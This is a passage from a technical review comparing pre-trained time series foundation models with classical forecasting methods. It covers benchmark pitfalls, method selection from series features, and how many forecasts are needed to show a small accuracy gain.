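A test on 101 American macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026 used outcomes more recent than TimesFM-3's documented training data. ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE, at 0.540, followed by TiRex and the classical average at 0.556 and TimesFM-3 at 0.607. The differences between these methods were not statistically significant. All four were much more accurate than the seasonal last value, at 0.896. However, the seasonal last value is a weak benchmark for price indices and interest rates because it repeats figures from a year earlier. A method could therefore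 have a third less error than this benchmark and still be only slightly more accurate than the plain last value.

### Learning from artificial series

A small model can benefit from pre-training on artificial series alone. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) present software that generates such series with 32 types of generator. They used it to pre-train a neural network and a tree-based model, and tested both on M4 series at five frequencies, with short and full histories.

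With only a few dozen observations, the pre-trained network had up to 34 per cent lower error than the same network trained from scratch. With the full history, its error was higher than that of the one trained from scratch at every frequency. A classical method had the lowest error in nine of the ten combinations of frequency and history. The models were small, so this result may not hold for models as large as TimesFM-3.

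Pre-training on artificial series failed for hourly data at every history length because the series contained no daily cycles. Adding daily cycles cut the pre-trained models' error by 43 to 63 per cent. A pre-trained model can therefore lose to a simple rule on a common pattern just because its training data lacked that pattern.

### Industrial sensors

On industrial sensor data, pre-trained models have beaten the last value by wide margins. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) assembles 187 forecasting tasks from nine public datasets. Five of the datasets have no fixed cycle, so their benchmark is the last value. The table gives relative errors for forecasts from five minutes to a few hours ahead.

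| Data | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil wells | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Offshore drilling | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Pipe-flow experiments | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Tablet manufacturing | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Air compressor on a metro train | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Consecutive sensor readings in this collection have a typical autocorrelation of 0.96, but a compressor that repeatedly fills and empties still follows a pattern that a model can predict.

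The only other method in the comparison was the seasonal last value, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a large network. For example, if the tablet readings scatter around a fixed level, a plain average would have a relative error of 0.71, slightly lower than the 0.73 and 0.74 of the pre-trained models.

Haugland and colleagues also trained small models on artificial series to test whether training for one kind of data worsens forecasts on others. Adding simulated oscillations lowered the error on oil wells with unstable flow, but made the model worse than the seasonal last value on most of 54 tasks from GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark. A half-and-half mixture of training data did best on the oil wells and recovered most of the accuracy lost elsewhere.

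### How much the benchmark wins prove

According to its developers, TimesFM-3 ranks first among pre-trained models on three public benchmarks, which average results over many datasets. Its wide lead is unlikely to be luck, and the model was also robust over short horizons in the simulations. It needs no fitting. Ebrahim and El-Kotory timed it at 25 milliseconds per series on a consumer graphics card, compared with 2.4 seconds for automatic ARIMA on one processor core. A company with 100,000 products and no forecasting staff could get reasonable forecasts for all of them within an hour.

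Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, accepts this practical benefit but argues that pre-trained models have not yet shown a general improvement in accuracy. Hyndman's main complaint is weak baselines. Christoph Bergmeir found in 2024 that papers on these models often implement the statistical methods badly, leave them out, or test single methods instead of the combinations that win competitions. On M4, the classical average was within 1 per cent of TimesFM-3, so omitting it would have made the model's advantage look much larger.

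Overlap between training and test data is a second reason for doubt. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking evaluation in the era of time series foundation models*, examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 models. Only about 6 per cent had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1 per cent could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points. Hyndman adds that a model can benefit even if it was not trained on the test series, because many series share the same shocks. Training data on one country's retail sales for 2020, for example, contains information about the pandemic's effect on another's. Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid direct overlap, and Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, assembled 50 fresh datasets for the purpose.

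Choosing datasets selectively can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a method comes first on 4 of 13 public datasets and near the bottom on the rest. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and in one of them the method ranks first on all four. Researchers may do this unintentionally, since testing on a few datasets saves computing time, and developers naturally keep working on the ones where their method shows promise.

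These doubts affect claims of higher accuracy more than claims of robustness. Ebrahim and El-Kotory's generated series cannot overlap with any training data, and TimesFM-3 stayed close to the best method on nearly all of them. It could not have memorised the macroeconomic data from 2025 and 2026 either, and on those data it was only about as accurate as the classical methods.

Hyndman advises organisations to run rolling-origin tests on their own data, include well-implemented statistical methods in the comparison, and account for the cost of running each method. To use TimesFM-3's weights commercially, a company would also need a separate agreement with Google, or it could use another model, such as TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-2.

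## Choosing a method from the characteristics of a series

No method in the earlier sections was the most accurate on every kind of series, so forecasters have long tried to choose one using features of the series. Features are numbers computed from the history alone, such as trend strength or autocorrelation. They predict fairly well how large forecast errors will be, but predict poorly which method will have the smallest error.

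### From maps to weights

In 2017, Kang, Hyndman and Smith-Miles described each M3 series by six features, including trend strength, seasonal strength, one-step autocorrelation and spectral entropy. Spectral entropy is near 0 when a few slow movements or regular cycles account for most of the variation, and near 1 when the series resembles noise. They reduced the six features to two coordinates, plotted every series on a map, and marked where each forecasting method did well. *FFORMPP* (2019) drew a similar map for the M4 series, on which weakly trended yearly, quarterly and monthly series form a cluster.

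FFORMA, the runner-up in the M4 competition, turned features into forecasts. Its developers hid the end of each series, recorded the loss of nine simple methods on the hidden part, and trained decision trees to convert a series' features into nine weights. According to *Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023), the training minimises

sum over series n and methods i of wᵢ(Fₙ) × Lₙᵢ,

where Fₙ is the list of features of series n, wᵢ is the weight of method i and Lₙᵢ is that method's loss on the series. For a new series, FFORMA computes the features, reads off the weights and averages the nine forecasts.

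FFORMA takes a weighted average of nine methods, one of which is the last-value forecast. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) reports that FFORMA's M4 score was 14 per cent lower than that of an equal average of the nine, and that averaging also beat picking the single best method. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) reports that the third-placed M4 entry also gave the last value a weight, alongside exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta. Of the M4 entries in Ebrahim and El-Kotory's 2026 test, FFORMA beat every pre-trained model by the widest margin. But it learned its weights from a very large collection of series similar to those it had to forecast, and few organisations have such a collection.

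### Hard series and lost causes

Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, sorted 1,290 series of application traffic at the payment company Alipay by trend strength, seasonal strength and forecastability, which they define as 1 minus spectral entropy. They split each feature into high and low, which gave eight groups of about 160 series. Averaged over ten methods, the absolute error was 3.64 times as large in the hardest group as in the easiest. Both groups had strong trends, but the easiest also had strong seasonality and high forecastability, and the hardest had neither. Error differed by a factor of 1.81 between series with high and low forecastability, a larger difference than for trend or seasonal strength.

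This finding concerns accuracy, not improvement over the last-value forecast. A long random walk also has low spectral entropy because slow movements dominate it, so it would count as highly forecastable even though no method beats its last value as a forecast.

The groups were less helpful for choosing a method. In the four strongly seasonal groups, the pre-trained model Chronos-2 had an error only 1 to 2 per cent lower than that of Crossformer, a neural network trained on the Alipay data. Crossformer's error was 4 to 48 per cent lower in the four weakly seasonal groups. According to the paper's text, pre-trained models did best in six of the eight groups, but its figures for these two models don't support that. Which type of model did better also depended on the length of the input. With 96 observations, the networks trained on the data had an average error of 0.343, against 0.455 for the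 pre-trained models. With 1,024 observations, the pre-trained models had the lower error, 0.245 against 0.299. In ten-minute data, 96 observations cover only 16 hours, so the input to a pre-trained model never includes a whole daily cycle, while the other networks learned the cycle in training.

The models' overall ranking had a correlation of 0.865 with their ranking on Timer, a collection of older public datasets, and Crossformer came first in both. A method that does well on one broad collection is therefore a reasonable default for another, whatever the features of the individual series.

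A German study of the electricity grid shows why a feature can look more useful than it is. *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (Feistel, Domagk and colleagues, 2026) forecasts 2,807 weekly series 36 weeks ahead. The crest factor (the largest value divided by the root mean square) and a measure of irregularity in short stretches of the series correlated strongly with the percentage error of the forecasts, but at most weakly with MASE. A crest factor close to 1 means that the series hardly departs from its usual level, so almost any forecast has a small percentage error. MASE removes most of that effect by dividing by the error of a simple benchmark.

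Feistel and colleagues also show a series that looked easy on both features but had a percentage error of 101 because its level shifted after the training period. Shu and Lampos (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Predictability Quantification of Multivariable Time Series*, measured how much such changes reduce a feature's usefulness. Their score is based on whether similar stretches of the past led to similar futures. On weather data, it had a correlation of 0.961 with the performance of a neural network. When they trained the network on one location and tested it on another, the correlation between the score from the training data and the performance fell to 0.088. Including the test data in the score raised the correlation to 0.684, but those data aren't available in advance. *Beyond Model Ranking*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, also finds that forecasting difficulty changes over time,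 and recommends judging errors against the difficulty of each example.

### Trend and complexity in the TIME benchmark

For the TIME benchmark, Qiao and colleagues split the series at the median of each of several features and compared 12 pre-trained models on the two halves. Most models improved more on the seasonal last-value forecast when the series had a strong trend, a nearly linear trend, or no stable mean.

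Much of the pre-trained models' larger advantage on trended series may come from the benchmark, because the seasonal last value lags a whole cycle behind any trend. The results do not show that these models also beat the last value or the drift forecast by a wider margin on trended series.

On weakly seasonal series, most of the models had a relative error of about 0.7 against the seasonal last value, which a plain average would achieve on pure noise. The models also differed little on series with high spectral entropy. They differed most on strongly seasonal and regular series, where there was more to learn.

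The models' ranking changed less across groups than the size of their gains did. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 were the top two in most groups. Toto ranked third on series without a stable mean and sixth on those with one. The order also shifted when Qiao and colleagues averaged over individual series instead of forecasting tasks, so small differences in rank are not robust.

### The spread of changes relative to levels

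*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Tan Jerome and Simon, 2026) examines how much history classical methods need before they outperform pre-trained models. It compares six pre-trained models with the seasonal last value, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost on 30 datasets, with the classical methods trained on between 2 and 100 per cent of the available history.

The noise ratio of a series is the standard deviation of its changes divided by the standard deviation of its levels. For a series with a stable mean, it equals √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the one-step autocorrelation. The ratio is below 1 exactly when ρ is above one half, which is also when the last value is a better forecast than the mean.

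| Result | Datasets | Median noise ratio | Autocorrelation it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model ahead at every training size | 16 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Classical method ahead with 5% of the history or less | 6 | 0.05 | 0.999 |
| Classical method ahead only with 20% or more | 8 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Tan Jerome and Simon found that classical methods won early on smooth series such as exchange rates, whose next value is nearly the same as the last, so a simple rule needs hardly any data. They had expected the opposite, that classical methods would catch up fastest on noisy series, where pre-training has little to offer.

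But smoothness alone did not determine which method was best. Long series of sensor readings from an electricity transformer (ETTm2) and a weather station both had a noise ratio of 0.04 and fairly strong seasonality. The best pre-trained model's error was 33 per cent lower than the best classical method's on the transformer data but 10 per cent higher on the weather data.

A random forest given four features (length, seasonal strength, noise ratio and average autocorrelation) assigned 40.0 per cent of the datasets to the right row of the table. Always choosing the most common row would have been right for 53.3 per cent. This result gives no reason to rely on features, though 30 datasets are too few to show that they are useless.

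One rule that held up is to start with a pre-trained model when a seasonal series has fewer than 700 training observations. Tan Jerome and Simon advise this because classical methods lost or could not be fitted while less than 20 per cent of that history was available. Classical methods later overtook the pre-trained models on half of the ten datasets of this kind, so the choice needs checking as the history grows. In all other cases, they recommend a trial on 5 to 10 per cent of the data. Their comparison somewhat favours pre-trained models, because it sets the best of six, chosen by test error, against the classical methods.

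### Past errors are a better guide than features

The trend-strength rule discussed earlier failed its test on left-out datasets. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) tried 36 other rules that used seasonal strength, trend, autocorrelation and changes in volatility to decide how to transform the input of a pre-trained model. None had a lower average MASE than choosing the transformation with the smallest errors on earlier data. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) got only modest gains from matching models to the structure of a series, and concludes that one feature or one error measure isn't enough.

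*Cadence* (Tacconelli, 2026) compresses time series by storing only the errors of TimesFM-3's forecasts, within a tolerance that the user sets. Compared with the best of six classical predictors, it made files smaller for all 297 combinations of series and tolerance in data on electricity demand and subway ridership, by a median of 21 per cent, but larger for all 27 combinations in data from scientific simulations. Tacconelli looked for an easily computed statistic that would predict when Cadence makes files smaller, but the two candidates had correlations of only −0.37 and 0.44. The paper recommends measuring the gain on a sample of one's own data.

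Past errors are also an imperfect guide to the best method. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tested several ways of estimating errors from past data. These identified the best of ten models between 15 and 36 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for a random pick. Choosing the second-best model may add little error, but at these rates there is limited benefit in choosing a separate method for each series.

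On Islam and Mohammed's marketplace data, a rule that picked methods by their past errors, and kept the firm's own method as a fallback, reduced the error by 23.5 per cent compared with always using the firm's method. This was 55 per cent of the reduction that a perfect choice in hindsight would have achieved. Using the best single method for every customer achieved 54 per cent, so tailoring the choice added very little to the benefit of replacing the firm's poor default.

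### Fifty-nine monthly series

*4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026) tests free forecasting software of the same name on ordinary series, using an appropriate benchmark. The software tunes ten machine-learning models, picks one by cross-validation within the training period, and uses the held-back data only once, to compare that model with a simple forecast. This benchmark is the last value or the training mean, whichever did better in training, and it was the last value for about 90 per cent of the series.

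Gogas ran it on 59 monthly M4 series, with a median of 62 test months. The table shows the percentage of series on which the chosen model beat the benchmark. In the last two rows, the models forecast the change from the latest value instead of the level, and the benchmark was almost always the drift forecast.

| | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels: lower error | 69 | 69 | 61 | 36 |
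| Levels: significantly lower | 44 | 47 | 39 | 8 |
| Changes: lower error | 86 | 83 | 73 | 41 |
| Changes: significantly lower | 51 | 47 | 39 | 15 |

Twelve months ahead, the models of changes beat the last value on 61 per cent of the series, but they beat the drift forecast on only 41 per cent. Someone who used only the last value as a benchmark would have credited machine learning with gains that can also be made by extending the average slope.

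Forecasting changes closed most of the gap between the software and ARIMA, as the average MASE shows.

| | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| Chosen model, levels | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| Chosen model, changes | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.31 |
| ARIMA | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.27 |

Cross-validation sometimes picked a flexible model that did well within the range of the training data but failed when the series moved beyond it. At twelve months, the models of levels had an error 61 per cent higher than the error from using the last value as the forecast. The framing of the target therefore mattered more than which of the ten models the software picked.

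Gogas also forecast US unemployment. The training data ended in early 2010, so the test period included the jump from 4.4 to 14.8 per cent in April 2020. At one month, no method improved on the last value by more than 1 per cent, and ARIMA's error was 17 per cent higher. At twelve months, gradient boosting's error was 19 per cent lower than the last value's, but cross-validation had not selected it, and a test that allowed for the search over ten models gave a p-value of 0.12.

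### A procedure, worked through on one series

The record of the feature rules suggests measuring the changes in the series, since a method must predict these to beat the last observation, and then checking the result on past data. Suppose a firm has 61 monthly values and therefore 60 changes. The changes have a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 4 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.3, with no seasonal pattern.

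If a series has a clear seasonal pattern, the simple benchmark should be either the last value from the same season or the seasonally adjusted last value, whichever had the lower past error. If each monthly figure is an average of daily prices, the benchmark should be the last daily price. For the series here, it is the plain last value.

The usual formula for the drift's t-statistic gives t = √60 × 0.5/4 = 0.97, which is below the 1.4 needed to justify extrapolating the slope. But that formula assumes the changes are independent. Allowing for their negative autocorrelation cuts the standard error from 0.52 to 0.33 and raises t to about 1.5, so the slope is a borderline case.

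A forecaster can use the autocorrelation of the changes to look up the possible gain over the last observation in the table. If the autocorrelation is negative, the smoothing weight comes from a model that treats the series as a moving level plus noise. If it is positive, the table is based on the assumption that a fixed share of each change carries over to the next month.

| Autocorrelation of changes | Best one-step forecast | Largest cut in squared error |
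|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | average of the whole history | 50% |
| −0.4 | smoothing, α = 0.50 | 20% |
| −0.3 | smoothing, α = 0.67 | 10% |
| −0.1 | smoothing, α = 0.90 | 1% |
| 0 | last value | 0% |
| +0.3 | last value + 0.3 × latest change | 9% |
| +0.5 | last value + 0.5 × latest change | 25% |

For this firm, the best smoothing weight is 0.67, which lowers the squared error by at most 10 per cent and the root mean squared error by at most 5 per cent. Estimating the weight from 60 changes raises that squared error by nearly 2 per cent. The autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.13, so the data are almost as consistent with a reduction in squared error of 3 per cent or 24 per cent.

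The choice of method depends on the horizon. Smoothing lowers the squared error by 1.6 units at every horizon, which is a tenth of the last value's squared error at one month and less than a fiftieth at twelve. The slope matters more at longer horizons. After correcting the estimated slope for noise, a forecaster would use a little over half of it, which would reduce the squared error by less than 1 per cent at one month and by about 11 per cent at twelve. Smoothing plus half the slope is roughly the Theta method. The twelve-month figure assumes that the slope will continue, and the estimated slope is only 1.5 standard errors from zero.

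**Testing on rolling origins.** Even if smoothing really is 10 per cent better, it will have the lower squared error only about four times in five when the firm fits the smoothing weight to the first three years and tests it on the remaining 24 months. It will pass a significance test only about one time in eight. A test this short can expose a method that fails badly, but it can't confirm a modest gain.

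These calculations use only the series' own past values. Promotions, upstream river flows or reported infections can predict changes that do not show up in the autocorrelation, so a forecaster who has such data should test them separately.

### Shrinking towards the last value

When the test can't settle the question, the forecaster does not have to choose. A combined forecast keeps only a share k of the method's predicted change d:

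last value + k × d,

where k lies between 0 and 1. Given a record of past forecasts, the k with the lowest squared error is the average of Δ × d divided by the average of d², where Δ is the actual change. If this k is below one half, the method on its own has done worse than the last value.

The estimate of k, like any other from a short record, is uncertain. In the firm's case, its standard error from 24 forecasts is about 0.6, too large to distinguish a perfect method from a worthless one. Setting k to one half is a sensible default because it keeps three quarters of the gain if the predicted changes are right on average and incurs only a quarter of the loss if they are pure noise.

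| | Whole predicted change | Half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted changes right on average | 10% lower squared error | 7.5% lower |
| Predicted changes unrelated to the outcome | 10% higher | 2.5% higher |

Suppose the firm's smoothed level was 100 last month and the new value is 106. Smoothing gives a forecast of 104, the last value gives 106, and the combination gives 105.

### How many forecasts a small gain takes to prove

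Suppose a method's predicted changes are right on average and account for a share g of the mean squared change, and that both the predicted changes and the remaining errors are normally distributed. The squared error of the last value then exceeds the method's by d² + 2de on each occasion, where e is the method's own error. The second term averages zero but varies much more than the first, so the gain is hard to see. The Diebold-Mariano statistic typically reaches 2 after

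16/g − 8

forecasts, and the chance of a significant result is then only about one half. An 80 per cent chance takes nearly twice as many.

| Cut in squared error (g) | Relative error (root mean square) | Forecasts for a typical statistic of 2 | Forecasts for an 80% chance of significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 790 | 1,550 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 310 | 610 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 150 | 300 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 70 | 140 |
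| 30% | 0.84 | 45 | 90 |

With monthly data, the firm would need 25 years of forecasts to have a good chance of showing a 10 per cent gain, and the series might well change its behaviour before then.

Real models do worse than the table suggests because they have to be estimated. Gogas simulated series of 300 months and tested the chosen model on the last 60. When predictors accounted for 30 per cent of the change, the gain was significant in 36 per cent of the simulations, whereas a forecaster who knew the exact rule would have succeeded in about 60 per cent. When predictors accounted for 5 per cent of the change, the gain was significant in 5 per cent of the simulations.

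Dropping the significance test would let through many models that beat the last value only by luck. In simulated random walks, this happened in 21 to 25 per cent of cases when cross-validation chose the model, and in 32 per cent when the best of ten models was picked on the test data. With the significance test, these false successes fell to 1 per cent or less.

The Clark-West test is more sensitive. It corrects for the noise that a larger model's predicted changes add to its error, and so tests whether the predictors contain any information about the change. To detect a 10 per cent gain, it needs about 45 forecasts instead of 150. In Gogas's simulations, it detected the strong signal 85 per cent of the time, but gave a false alarm in 7 to 13 per cent of the random walks, more than the intended 5 per cent. Even when the predictors do contain information, the model's forecasts may still be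 less accurate than the last value.

Organisations with many similar series can do better by pooling them. Fifty products with 24 forecasts each give 1,200 forecasts, more than enough to detect a 10 per cent gain if the errors are independent. A holiday or supply problem that affects all fifty at once reduces the effective number. Pooling can also provide a shared smoothing weight, which is usually more reliable than fifty separate estimates.

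### When a small gain is worth its cost

The evidence required to adopt a method should depend on what the method costs to run. 4Cast Lab labels a model "useful" only if its root mean squared error is at least 10 per cent below the benchmark's and the difference is significant. The firm's ideal smoothing forecast, at 5 per cent, could not qualify. That standard is reasonable for a model that needs data feeds, maintenance and a specialist, but too strict for exponential smoothing, which takes one line of arithmetic and can do little harm when shrunk halfway to the last value.

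The financial benefit of a more accurate forecast depends on how errors affect costs. The buffer stock needed for a given level of service is roughly proportional to the root mean squared error, so a company with £2 million of buffer stock could hold £100,000 less if that error fell by 5 per cent. If holding stock costs 20 per cent of its value a year, the company would save £20,000 annually, which would easily cover the cost of a smoothing formula but not the cost of a new member of staff.

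In other uses, such as lossless compression, even a large improvement in accuracy is worth little. Tacconelli found that on hourly counts of visits to English Wikipedia, TimesFM-3's average error was a third lower than a simple linear predictor's. But the space needed to store a value exactly falls only with the logarithm of the error, so the better forecasts saved 0.6 bits out of about 20 per value, or 3 per cent.
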